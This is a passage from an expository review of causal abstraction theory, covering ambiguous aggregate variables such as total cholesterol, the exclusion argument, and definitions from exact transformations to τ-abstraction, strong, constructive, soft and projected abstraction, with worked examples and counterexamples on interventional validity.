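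No high-level model fits the third owner's experiment, even with a hidden confounder. Revenue in that experiment is always exactly $1 per sale. A model that gives this result whatever the hidden influences are must also predict that revenue never varies for a given total on ordinary days, which is false.

Conversely, an implementation can hide confounding that exists in the detailed model. Suppose a promotion increases full-price sales and also brings in revenue directly. Ordinary data then exaggerate the effect of full-price sales on revenue. If the full prices differ enough, the owner can choose a mix of products that changes revenue by exactly the exaggerated amount, with the same spread, and the high-level model will predict the experiment correctly. If all full prices are equal, changing the mix does not affect revenue, so no such implementation exists.

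The term "confounding" is debatable here. Zhu and colleagues use it whenever setting the high-level cause gives a different distribution from observing it. Dong says that the misleading association with such variables does not come from confounding, and that the remedy is to choose better variables. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Shop B's detailed model has no hidden common cause, but anyone who saw only total sales and revenue would have the same reason to suspect one as in an ordinary confounded study.

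Zhu and colleagues find an implementation that works generally, which they call the natural implementation. It sets the high-level variable to a value and draws the detailed variables from their usual distribution given that value, as Shop A does. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, the effect always matches the observational data. One can use this implementation without knowing the detailed mechanisms. VanderWeele and Hernán's imaginary trial does the same with exercise. For a small increase in total cholesterol, dividing the increase between LDL and HDL in proportion to their variances, which here means equally, would give the same average effect.

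What is natural, however, depends on the population and can also depend on the other variables in the model. Suppose one aggregate affects a second, which affects a third. When we set the second, we could draw its details from their usual distribution given its own value alone, or given the value of the first aggregate too. Zhu and colleagues prove that the choice makes no difference to the third exactly when the third is independent of the first given the second. If the third is not independent in this way, the simple chain is the wrong high-level model and needs another arrow.

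Zhu and colleagues note that the molecules of a gas in equilibrium have the same distribution whether somebody has set the volume or pressure or only observed it. This is not guaranteed for diets or sales campaigns.

### The exclusion argument

A more general form of the difficulty, which applies even when every implementation has the same effect, comes from the philosophical debate about whether mental states can cause anything. Many philosophers accept non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states are distinct from brain states but "supervene" on them, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. In the exclusion argument, critics reply that if the brain state is already enough to make a person's arm move, the mental state does not contribute to causing the movement.

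Several philosophers thought that Woodward's theory of causation defeated this argument, as Baumgartner recounts. After all, changing what people want does change what they do. He argues that Woodward's original conditions lead to the opposite conclusion. Total cholesterol supervenes on LDL and HDL, so the reasoning is easy to follow there:

1. The total cannot change unless LDL or HDL changes.
2. Any action that changes the total therefore changes at least one of them.
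3. LDL and HDL affect heart disease directly, and not by way of the total.
4. The action therefore affects heart disease by a path that bypasses the total, which Woodward's third condition forbids.

So no action is an intervention on the total with respect to heart disease, and the total cannot cause it. Woodward's test for a direct cause leads to the same conclusion, because it requires changing the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to a desire and the brain state it depends on. It would also apply to total cholesterol if LDL and HDL were equally harmful, so it would rule out useful summary variables as causes, as well as misleading ones.

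Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the standard exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what to control for. It makes sense to hold diet fixed when testing the effect of exercise, because the two can vary separately. But it is impossible to hold LDL and HDL fixed while changing their sum, so an experiment isn't flawed for failing to do so.

His amended definition makes an exception to the third and fourth conditions for the variables that a high-level variable supervenes on. An action may affect the outcome through them and need not be independent of them. We also don't hold them fixed when testing for direct causation. The action still may not affect the outcome by any other path that bypasses the high-level variable. So a drug that raises LDL can be an intervention on total cholesterol with respect to heart disease, but not if it also raises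 blood pressure by a separate route.

Baumgartner objects that the weakened theory no longer supports the non-reductive physicalists' claim that mental states have an influence of their own. Every permitted intervention on a mental state also changes the brain state, so an experiment would have the same result whether or not the mental state contributed anything. This objection is strong against anyone who thinks an effect must be produced either by the whole or by its parts. It is weaker against Woodward, who holds that causal claims only concern what would change under interventions, and who can therefore deny that there is any further fact about whether the mental state contributed.

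The amendment also leaves the effect of total cholesterol ambiguous, even though it allows total cholesterol to be a cause. A drug that raises LDL and a drug that raises HDL both count as interventions on the total, although the first harms the heart and the second protects it.

Applying the amended definition also requires knowing which variables are parts of the variable being intervened on and which are side effects. Suppose a diet makes people lose muscle as well as fat. Losing muscle is one way of lowering body mass index, because muscle is part of body weight. But if the variable is body fat, the muscle loss is a side effect and may disqualify the diet as an intervention on it. People may also disagree about what a variable consists of. Dong gives the example of race, which some define by biology, some by ancestry and some by social treatment, so even an ideal intervention on race would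 mean different things to different people.

Gebharter (2024) questions another premise of the exclusion argument, that mental states strictly supervene on physical ones. If the physical state only made a mental state more or less probable, the mental state could in principle vary while the physical state stayed the same, and Woodward's original conditions might be satisfiable. This may be worth considering for minds, but it cannot help with total cholesterol or total sales, because a sum cannot vary while its components stay the same.

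### Refining, fixing or averaging

Researchers who find that a variable is ambiguous can replace it with its parts, specify how to change it, or average over the ways of changing it. For the cholesterol example with normal distributions, these choices give different answers to the question of what happens when the total rises by 1:

| Choice | Change in average heart disease |
|---|---|
| Use LDL and HDL separately | +2 per unit of LDL, −1 per unit of HDL |
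| Always raise LDL | +2 |
| Use the natural implementation | +½ |
| Raise LDL in three quarters of patients and HDL in the rest | +1¼ |

Refining the variable gives the most information, and Dong recommends it when the parts have very different effects. But a coarse variable is usually easier to measure and covers more cases, so some ambiguity may be worth accepting. Refining may also have no obvious stopping point, since the parts may have parts of their own. Sometimes restricting the question to similar cases is enough. For example, more diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with the same diversity may differ in how their species interact. Dong suggests that diversity can still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems where the interactions are similar.

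Fixing an implementation suits someone who controls the details, such as a company that decides how to raise its sales. If nothing confounds the details, existing data already show the effect of the natural implementation. But it can be costly to carry out. For example, a retailer with thousands of shampoos would have to set the sales of each one to a randomly drawn amount.

Averaging suits someone who cannot control the details but knows how often each implementation occurs, as with patients and surgeons. Without that knowledge, someone has to choose the weights, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that practitioners would easily agree on them. An average can also hide a difference that matters. A health service might want to know that its cholesterol drugs raise heart disease by 1¼ on average, but a patient about to take one needs to know which kind of drug it is.

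## How do theories of causal abstraction match interventions across levels?

Total cholesterol makes a poor variable because two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Theories of causal abstraction provide a general test for this kind of failure. The test compares a detailed, low-level model with a simpler, high-level one and checks whether their predicted effects match for a list of allowed interventions. Since the models have different variables, the test needs a rule for which low-level intervention corresponds to which high-level one. The main definitions of causal abstraction differ in how freely one may choose that rule.

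### Two routes to the same answer

Two functions connect the models. The abstraction map, τ, turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. The intervention map, ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. Given a low-level intervention i, we can work out its result in the low-level model and then apply τ. Or we can translate i into ω(i) and work out the result in the high-level model. The two routes must lead to the same place:

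τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

L(i) is the distribution of the low-level variables after intervention i, and H(j) is the distribution of the high-level variables after intervention j. Applying τ to a distribution means applying it to every state. A diagram of the two routes "commutes" when both routes give the same distribution.

Massidda and colleagues give a simple example. In the low-level model, X₁ and X₂ are whole numbers that come from outside the model, and X₃ = X₁ × X₂. The high-level model includes only whether each number is even or odd, so Y₃ is even if Y₁ or Y₂ is even, and odd otherwise. τ replaces each number with "even" or "odd", and ω does the same to the value that an intervention sets. Suppose the outside inputs are 3 and 5.

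| Low-level intervention | Low-level result | After applying τ | Matching high-level intervention | High-level result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 5, 15 | odd, odd, odd | None | odd, odd, odd |
| do(X₂ = 4) | 3, 4, 12 | odd, even, even | do(Y₂ = even) | odd, even, even |
| do(X₃ = 8) | 3, 5, 8 | odd, odd, even | do(Y₃ = even) | odd, odd, even |

The third and fifth columns agree, as they would for any inputs, because a product is even exactly when at least one factor is even. If the high-level rule were "Y₃ is even if Y₁ and Y₂ are both even", the columns would still agree in the first row but not in the second, where the high-level model would predict an odd product.

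Setting X₂ to 4 and setting it to 6 both correspond to do(Y₂ = even). The high-level model makes one prediction for both, so they must have the same effect on whether the product is even. Raising LDL and raising HDL both raise total cholesterol, but they don't meet the equivalent requirement because they affect heart disease differently.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call a high-level model an "exact transformation" of a low-level one if the equation holds for some ω that meets two conditions. Every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that anyone who can carry out the low-level interventions can also carry out all the high-level ones. The map ω must also preserve the order of interventions, in which one precedes another if the second sets everything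 the first sets, to the same values, and possibly more. For example, do(X₁ = 0) precedes do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0).

To show why order matters, they use a low-level model with X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise and a high-level model that keeps only the sum X₁ + X₂ and X₃. Without intervention, X₂ always equals −X₁, so the sum is always 0. After do(X₂ = 0), the sum equals X₁ and varies. An ω that ignored order could match "no intervention" with setting the sum to 0, and match do(X₂ = 0) with "no intervention". All the distributions would agree, but the high-level model would describe an untouched system as intervened on.

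Requiring only that "no intervention" corresponds to "no intervention" is not enough. Suppose instead that X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Then do(X₂ = 0) fixes the sum at 1, and do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0) fixes it at 0. At the low level, we can turn the first intervention into the second by also setting X₁ to 0. At the high level, the corresponding interventions set the sum to different values, so we would have to undo one to perform the other.

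Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications are exact transformations, but only for limited sets of interventions. One is leaving out variables. In a chain X → Z → Y, we can drop Z if no allowed intervention sets it.

Another example is averaging. Suppose n causes have linear effects on m outcomes, and each cause has the same total effect, a, on the outcomes. Then the average outcome equals an/m times the average cause, plus noise. (The paper mistakenly prints a/m.) With two causes that each raise a single outcome by 2 per unit, the outcome is 4 times their average, plus noise. LDL and HDL don't meet this condition, since in the earlier example one has an effect of 2 and the other has an effect of −1. The allowed interventions set all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. Setting only one cause doesn't fix the average, so it doesn't correspond to a hard intervention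 on the average.

The last simplification describes only where a changing system settles. Suppose that at each step, X becomes half the previous value of Y plus 1, and Y becomes half the previous value of X plus 1. Both settle at 2. If an intervention holds X at 4 throughout, Y settles at 3. A high-level model with X = Y/2 + 1 and Y = X/2 + 1 gives the same answers, as long as the allowed interventions hold a variable at one value for all time. The high-level graph has a cycle, even though the low-level graph, whose arrows all run forwards in time, has none. Deriving a cyclic causal model in this way gives it a clear meaning, which such models otherwise tend to lack.

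Exact transformations can also be chained. If a model of brain regions is an exact transformation of a model of neurons, and a model of behaviour is an exact transformation of the brain-region model, then the behaviour model is an exact transformation of the neuron model.

### Deriving ω from τ

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to find, partly because a convenient probability distribution can hide a difference between the models. Suppose heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise, everybody has equal levels of LDL and HDL, and the allowed interventions always set both to the same value. Then a high-level model in which heart disease equals half the total plus noise counts as an exact transformation. It would fail in any population where some people had more LDL than HDL.

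Beckers and Halpern therefore define a "uniform transformation", for which the test must succeed whatever the distribution of the low-level outside inputs. Their motivating example takes two unrelated models, allows no interventions on either, and lets τ send every state of one to the single state in which the other always ends up. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern say that neither is a uniform transformation of the other, but this seems to be a mistake, because the low-level distribution makes no difference if τ sends every state to the same place. They later add the condition that τ must be able to reach every high-level state, which does exclude the example.

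A more serious problem is that the freedom to choose ω can hide a difference in causal structure. Take two models of the variables X₁ and X₂, which can each be 0 or 1. In the first model, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, neither affects the other. Suppose the allowed interventions on the first model set X₁, while those on the second set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω match do(X₁ = 0) with do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0). Both interventions leave both variables at 0, so the equation holds in both directions. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first, because ω matches interventions on X₁ alone with interventions that also set X₂.

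Beckers and Halpern respond by calculating ω from τ:

1. List every low-level state that is compatible with the intervention, ignoring the mechanisms. For do(X₁ = 0), these are the states (0, 0) and (0, 1).
2. Apply τ to each of them.
3. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω returns that intervention. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no counterpart.

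In the copying example, τ changes nothing, so do(X₁ = 0) can only correspond to do(X₁ = 0), and the trick no longer works. In the multiplication example, τ maps the states compatible with do(X₂ = 4) to the states in which Y₂ is even and the other variables are unrestricted, so the procedure correctly gives do(Y₂ = even).

In another example, the high-level model is more detailed than the low-level one because it adds a switch. When the switch is on, the high-level model behaves just like the low-level model, and when it is off, the other variables can behave in any way. If τ always sets the switch to "on", the low-level model does not constrain how the high-level model behaves when the switch is off. Beckers and Halpern exclude this case by requiring τ to be surjective, which means that every high-level state must come from some low-level state.

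With these repairs, they arrive at "τ-abstraction". It requires a surjective τ, allowed high-level interventions that are exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones, and a surjective function from low-level to high-level outside inputs under which the two routes agree in every individual case. It no longer requires a separate condition on order because, as Massidda and colleagues note, an ω derived in this way always preserves order and matches "no intervention" with "no intervention". *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also does without a separate ω. Its framework takes the effects of interventions as basic instead of deriving them from equations, and a single map determines how both the variables and these effects transform.

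Beckers and Halpern illustrate the procedure with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposal after a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records each group's total yes votes and the winner. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total. Making only voter 3 vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total could then be anything from 1 to 33, and no high-level intervention leaves exactly those possibilities open.

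### Passing one list and failing a longer one

Whether one model is a τ-abstraction of another still depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern give an example that we can picture as two lamps and three switches. Each lamp has its own switch, X₁ or X₂, and a third switch, X₃, turns on both lamps. The high-level model has one variable for each lamp, Y₁ and Y₂, where 1 means "on". τ sets Y₁ to 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ to 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. In both models, each variable has its own outside input and no variable affects another.

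Suppose every allowed intervention holds the third switch off, whatever else it does. The high-level model then passes, and the counterparts of these interventions include every possible intervention on the lamps. Now suppose we also allow leaving the switches alone. In one case in the table, the outside inputs turn the first two switches off and the third on. The corresponding high-level inputs leave both lamps off.

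| Low-level intervention | Matching high-level intervention | Lamps according to the low-level model | Lamps according to the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X₃ = 0) | None | off, off | off, off |
| do(X₁ = 1, X₃ = 0) | do(Y₁ = 1) | on, off | on, off |
| do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 0) | do(Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 1) | on, on | on, on |
| None | None | on, on | off, off |

Choosing different high-level inputs would not remove the mismatch. The first and last rows both correspond to "no intervention" at the high level, where the high-level model can produce only one outcome, but the low-level model produces two. The high-level model correctly predicts every experiment in which somebody holds the third switch off, but it is wrong about how the system behaves when nobody intervenes.

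This happens because ω depends only on which states an intervention leaves possible. Holding the third switch off still leaves all four combinations of lamps possible, so the procedure translates this intervention as doing nothing, even when the intervention turns both lamps off.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

"Strong" abstraction replaces the chosen list of interventions with the longest possible one. It allows every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and it requires these counterparts to include every high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern took this step because they wanted a relation that depends only on the models and τ, not because of a counterexample. The lamps fail this test because the longest list always includes leaving the switches alone.

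Beckers and Halpern don't think every useful abstraction has to be strong. In one of their examples, the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone still leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates to no intervention at the high level. But doubling the mass of a 1 kg object moving at 1 metre per second raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule. The abstraction isn't strong, but it works well if the allowed interventions set mass, speed and height together or leave all three alone.

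Another example has a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. Because the halves share a quarter of the grid, the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No low-level intervention fixes one count and leaves the other completely free, so the only high-level interventions with a low-level counterpart set both counts. The problem is the choice of high-level variables, since a single count of the black pixels in the two halves together would give a strong abstraction.

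"Constructive" abstraction adds the condition that τ divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group, and the high-level model ignores any low-level variables left over. The three groups of voters fit this pattern, as do all three of Rubenstein and colleagues' simplifications. The lamps do not, because both depend on the third switch. Beckers and Halpern introduced this condition, too, without a counterexample to fix. They were describing what researchers usually do when they combine small variables into larger ones, and they expected this definition to be the most useful in practice.

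They also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical exceptions. John Wentworth doubted this in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a blog post about their paper. His first counterexample treated a fluid as an abstraction of colliding particles, where the particles in a given region keep changing. He later withdrew it because it was not a τ-abstraction. His replacement is a low-level model that shuffles some of its variables at random and records the shuffle. The high-level model uses the record to put them back in order. Every unshuffled variable then depends on the record, so the low-level variables do not divide into separate groups. The example is tentative, because Wentworth could not rule out that some other τ would make the same pair constructive, but it does show why one might want abstractions that are not constructive, since the location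 of a quantity can vary from case to case.

### Soft interventions

The procedure for finding ω relies on two different hard interventions always leaving different sets of states possible. Soft interventions, which replace a mechanism with another that may still depend on its causes, often leave the same states possible. In the multiplication example, replacing X₃ = X₁ × X₂ with X₃ = X₁ + X₂ leaves both even and odd results possible, as does the original mechanism.

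Massidda and colleagues first try a direct extension, which compares the values that the new mechanisms can produce. This works as long as all the high-level interventions are hard. For example, a soft intervention might replace the mechanism for X₂ with one that doubles its outside input. The result is always even, so this soft intervention corresponds to the hard intervention do(Y₂ = even).

If high-level interventions can be soft too, ω may no longer be unique. Massidda and colleagues change the example so that X₂ equals its outside input times (X₁ + 1). If X₁ is odd, then X₁ + 1 is even, and so is X₂. The two numbers are therefore never both odd. Now replace the mechanism for X₃ with X₁ + X₂. Two different high-level rules seem to describe this change equally well:

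| X₁ and X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | "Even if Y₁ and Y₂ match" | "Even if both are even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both even | even | even | even |
| Even and odd | odd | odd | odd |
| Odd and even | odd | odd | odd |
| Both odd (never happens) | even | even | odd |

The earlier definition compares the models' behavior for each setting of the outside inputs. The rules differ only in a case that never arises, so this comparison cannot be used to choose between them.

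Massidda and colleagues' "soft abstraction" also requires the mechanisms to agree for every setting of the variables, including settings that no outside input would produce. Only the first rule meets this requirement. Massidda and colleagues prove that ω is then unique, and they give a formula for it in models where each high-level variable depends on particular low-level variables. A high-level variable's new mechanism is found by taking any values of its parents, choosing low-level values that τ maps to them, running the altered low-level mechanisms, and applying τ to the result.

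They apply the formula to a circuit that adds two bits. At the low level, X₃ is the carry bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and X₄ is the units bit. At the high level, Y₃ is simply the sum, 2 × X₃ + X₄. Fixing the units bit at 1 is a hard intervention on the circuit, but the carry bit still responds to the inputs:

| Inputs | Normal sum | Sum after do(X₄ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
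| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

The matching high-level intervention is therefore soft, with the new rule Y₃ = 2 × Y₁ × Y₂ + 1. Together with the doubling example, this shows that a hard intervention at either level can match a soft one at the other. A definition that allows only hard interventions at both levels could not describe what happened to the sum.

The stricter requirement can rule out a simplification that seems harmless, such as leaving out an intermediate variable, because it compares a single application of the mechanisms from any starting state. Suppose A copies X and B copies A, and the high-level model leaves out A, so that B copies X directly. If nobody intervenes on A, this is a τ-abstraction. But if X is 0, A is 1 and B is 0, applying the low-level mechanisms once makes B equal 1, because B copies A, while the high-level mechanism makes B equal 0,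 because B copies X. The simplification therefore fails to be a soft abstraction because of a state that never occurs.

### When implementations disagree

All these definitions require low-level values that τ maps to the same high-level value to have the same effects, at least under the allowed interventions. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a general version of this requirement the "abstract invariance condition". It holds if, for any outside inputs, whenever τ maps two low-level states to the same high-level state, it also maps the results that the low-level mechanisms produce from them to the same high-level result. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume the condition without being able to check it. It is likely to fail when an algorithm compresses data without regard to cause and effect.

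In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, but one pays out on 90% of claims and the other on only 10%. The expensive plan also pays out on 90%. If an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, the effect of giving somebody a cheap plan is ambiguous, and no τ-abstraction can include that intervention.

A "projected abstraction" gives the intervention a meaning by averaging. Xia and Bareinboim interpret a hard intervention at the high level as a soft intervention at the low level, which chooses at random among the ways of carrying it out. Each way gets the probability it would normally have, given the variable's causes. Here the cause is the company:

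| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with the good cheap plan | 40% | 10% |
| Customers with the bad cheap plan | 10% | 40% |
| Customers with the expensive plan | 50% | 50% |
| Share of cheap plans that are good | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of approval after do(plan = cheap) | 0.74 | 0.26 |

For the first company, the last figure is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the companies have equal shares of the market, as the example first assumes, the overall chance is 0.50. (Xia and Bareinboim give 0.596, because they switch to market shares of 70% and 30%.)

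To construct the high-level model, Xia and Bareinboim split the plan into its price, which the analyst records, and the information the analyst loses, which is whether a cheap plan is the good one. The lost information becomes an outside input to the mechanism for approving claims. It still depends on the company, so the high-level graph needs a new arrow from company to approval, even though the company affects approval only through the plan in the low-level model. More generally, when a variable loses information that matters, its causes may gain direct arrows to its effects, and two of its effects may gain a hidden common cause. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the graph with these additions captures all the constraints on the high-level variables. Analysts can then apply standard methods to that graph to find which effects they can estimate from the available data. In the example, comparing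 customers of the same company and averaging over companies is enough.

Xia and Bareinboim also prove that the constructed model agrees with the low-level model on every high-level question about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. This agreement depends on interpreting each high-level intervention as their particular random choice. That choice closely resembles Zhu and colleagues' natural implementation, with the variable's causes taken into account. Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other choices would give other projected abstractions.

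The averaging also changes what a hard intervention is. Normally, do(X = x) makes the old mechanism for X irrelevant. In a projected abstraction, the old mechanism still affects the result, because it determines which plan "cheap" usually refers to. If the first company started selling the bad plan to most of its cheap customers, the effect of do(plan = cheap) would fall, even though neither plan had changed.

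Researchers can also keep the original requirement and measure how badly a model violates it. A comment on Wentworth's post describes later work that averages the disagreement between the two routes over the low-level interventions likely to implement a given high-level intervention. A model of room temperature would then have a small average error even if it were wrong about what happens when somebody freezes half the room and burns the other half, because people rarely change the temperature that way. Xia and Bareinboim mention another relaxation, from their earlier work, in which a high-level model only has to match the low-level one on particular questions. It could be a valid abstraction for the effect of one variable on another even if the two models differ on other questions.

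### Interventions as queries

In the definitions so far, ω translates specific interventions such as do(X₂ = 4). Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, argue that the value 4 is not essential to the operation. In their account, do(X₂) deletes the mechanism for X₂ and leaves its value open. This change is purely syntactic because it alters the model's diagram in the same way whatever value is chosen later. Setting the open value to 4 gives do(X₂ = 4).

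Lorenz and Tull call do(X₂), with the value of X₂ left blank, a "query". They prove that constructive abstraction is equivalent to having a translation of queries from the high level to the low level under which the two models agree however the blank is filled. In the multiplication example, do(Y₂) translates to do(X₂). Setting X₂ to a number and applying τ to the result must match setting Y₂ to the corresponding "even" or "odd". Applying τ to the value in the blank also gives the map ω for specific interventions.

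The new approach requires far fewer translations when many low-level interventions correspond to one high-level intervention. In the election example, there are about 8.6 billion ways to fix the votes of 33 people, but only 34 possible totals. In the older approach, ω maps each of these combinations to a total. In the new one, "set the total of group 1" is translated once, to "set the votes of group 1", although the resulting equation still has to hold for every combination.

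The change also limits which interventions a researcher can exclude. With specific interventions, a researcher could allow do(X₂ = 4) but exclude do(X₂ = 6), and so avoid testing an inconvenient value. A query with a blank covers every value of the variable, so the researcher can only choose which variables to set. This seems an improvement when the aim is to describe how a system works, but it is too demanding if some values are impossible to produce.

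Lorenz and Tull use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, and their definition does not require queries to be any particular kind of intervention. They extend it to counterfactual questions and to quantum circuits. They also introduce a stronger form of abstraction in which each high-level mechanism, not just each query, must match some combination of low-level mechanisms. In the example where A copies X and B copies A, the single high-level mechanism would match the two low-level mechanisms in sequence, so leaving out A would not cause the problem it causes for soft abstraction.

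The lamp example does not fit constructive abstraction, because the lamps do not each have a separate set of switches. The models agreed only because the allowed interventions held the third switch at one value. For such cases, Lorenz and Tull keep a second kind of abstraction, which translates specific interventions from the low level to the high level. Exact transformations are of this kind, so they still need an ω and a list of the interventions that ω applies to.

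## Does a valid abstraction predict the effects of actions correctly?

Every definition of causal abstraction compares one model with another, but a model has to match the world to predict what an action will do. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a valid abstraction can fail to match the world. They think researchers have chosen between the definitions mainly by intuition about which models ought to count as abstractions of which. They propose a standard based on interventional validity instead. A model is interventionally valid if every action that counts as an intervention has the effect the model predicts. A good transformation should preserve this validity when the low-level model has it, and might create it when the low-level model lacks it.

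### One number as two digits

Their first counterexample has a single low-level variable, X, which takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. Each of the four available actions sets X to one of these values. The low-level model predicts all four results correctly, which is easy with only one variable.

The high-level model represents X as two binary digits, so that 1 becomes 00, 2 becomes 01, 3 becomes 10 and 4 becomes 11. When nobody intervenes, the digits behave like two independent coin flips, so the model has a variable for each digit and no arrow between them.

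This model is a τ-abstraction of the first. Every pair of digits comes from some value of X, and ω maps do(X = 1) to setting both digits to 0, do(X = 2) to setting the first to 0 and the second to 1, and so on. The two routes give the same result for each of these interventions and when nobody intervenes.

Suppose somebody sets X to 1, which makes the second digit 0. Under the single-node interpretation, an action can count as an intervention on one variable whatever else it does, so this action counts as setting the second digit to 0. The high-level model predicts that the first digit will still be a coin flip, but that digit is always 0. A valid low-level model therefore has an invalid τ-abstraction.

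The high-level model fails only if the action counts as an intervention on one digit, and ω never produces such an intervention. For ω to produce "set the second digit to 0", some intervention on X would have to leave exactly the values 1 and 3 possible, and no hard intervention does. The four interventions that ω does produce all set both digits, and the high-level model predicts their effects correctly. If the list contains only these four, the model is valid even under the single-node interpretation. It fails because Jørgensen and colleagues add an intervention that the abstraction does not cover.

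With that intervention on the list, the verdict also depends on the interpretation:

| Interpretation | What counts as setting only the second digit to 0 | Is the high-level model valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by ω | Nothing | Yes |
| Circular | Nothing | Yes |
| Perfect interventions only | Nothing | Yes |
| Single-node | Setting X to 1, and setting X to 3 | No |
| Simplest action | Whichever of those two is simpler | No |

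The last row would change if people could also choose between 1 and 3 by flipping a coin. That action makes the second digit 0 and leaves the first random, as the model predicts. If complexity is the inverse of entropy, the coin flip is also the simplest way to make the second digit 0.

The example shows that the high-level model can mislead a reader who doesn't have ω, because someone who sees two unconnected variables will naturally expect to be able to set one and leave the other alone. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction rules the example out, because it requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. Jørgensen and colleagues chose τ-abstraction as the strictest definition that still lets researchers restrict the low-level interventions.

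In their second counterexample, which concerns soft abstraction, the high-level model fails under the perfect-only interpretation. They take the earlier circuit that adds two bits and include an extra bit that affects nothing. The extra bit and the two inputs are coin flips. The only available action sets the extra bit to 0 and the units bit of the sum to 1. The sum is then 3 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.5. Since the sum still depends on the inputs, the action counts as a perfect intervention on the extra bit alone. For that intervention, the high-level model wrongly predicts the usual average of 1. Here too, ω would have given the right answer of 1.5, because it translates the action's intervention as both setting the extra bit and replacing the rule for the sum.

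### A sum that works better than its parts

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example in which simplifying a model makes it valid. X₁ and X₂ are independent and each follow N(0, 1), and

X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise.

People can set X₁, X₂ or both to any values. Under the single-node interpretation, this low-level model is not valid, because setting X₁ to 3 and X₂ to 4 counts as do(X₁ = 3), for which the model predicts that X₂ will still vary.

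The high-level model keeps only X₃ and the sum S = X₁ + X₂, with an arrow from S to X₃. Every available action changes S without changing how X₃ depends on S, so each behaves like an intervention on S alone. The high-level model is therefore valid under both the single-node and the perfect-only interpretations, whichever interventions are on the list.

Even so, it is not a τ-abstraction:

| Action | Actual distribution of S | Translation by ω | Prediction for S |
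|---|---|---|---|
| None | N(0, 2) | None | N(0, 2) |
| Set X₁ to 3 | N(3, 1) | None | N(0, 2) |
| Set X₁ to 3 and X₂ to 4 | always 7 | do(S = 7) | always 7 |

Setting X₁ to 3 leaves X₂ free, so the sum could still be anything, and ω maps the intervention to doing nothing. The same thing happened in the two-lamp example when somebody held the third switch off. Under the single-node interpretation, setting X₁ to 3 counts as a stochastic intervention that draws S from N(3, 1), and the model's prediction is correct.

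The two approaches disagree partly because they require different kinds of agreement between models. Beckers and Halpern use hard interventions and require the models to agree in each individual case, while Jørgensen and colleagues only require the right distribution. Suppose X₁ and X₂ would have been 0 and 1 in one case, and 1 and 0 in another. The sum is 1 both times, but setting X₁ to 3 makes it 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the original sum is not enough to predict the new one.

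The sum predicts X₃ well because X₁ and X₂, unlike LDL and HDL, have equal effects. Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition excludes sums like total cholesterol, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats a similar condition as a prerequisite for interventional validity. Meeting the condition does not guarantee validity under every interpretation. The binary digits meet it trivially, since no two values of X share the same pair of digits, but they still fail under the single-node interpretation.

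Jørgensen and colleagues see the example as a new reason to use a high-level model even when a detailed one is available, because the high-level model may be right about actions that the detailed one gets wrong. But the detailed model was wrong only about X₂, and the high-level model avoids that error by making no prediction about X₂. In the extreme case, a model whose only variable is always 0 is also valid. Jørgensen and colleagues note this and suggest further requirements, such as that the high-level model lose little information or keep some aspect of the system that the researcher cares about.

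### Which level comes first?

Researchers could avoid the failures with the digits and the circuit by using ω to define what counts as a high-level intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues spell out the interpretation that ω seems to imply, in which an action counts as a high-level intervention j if and only if it counts as some low-level intervention i that ω translates as j.

Under this interpretation, an abstraction does preserve validity, as long as the high-level outside inputs have the matching distribution:

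1. Suppose an action counts as the high-level intervention j. It then counts as some low-level intervention i, with ω(i) = j.
2. If the low-level model is valid, the action produces L(i), the distribution which that model predicts.
3. The high-level variables therefore have the distribution τ(L(i)).
4. Since the two routes agree, τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) = H(j), which is what the high-level model predicts.

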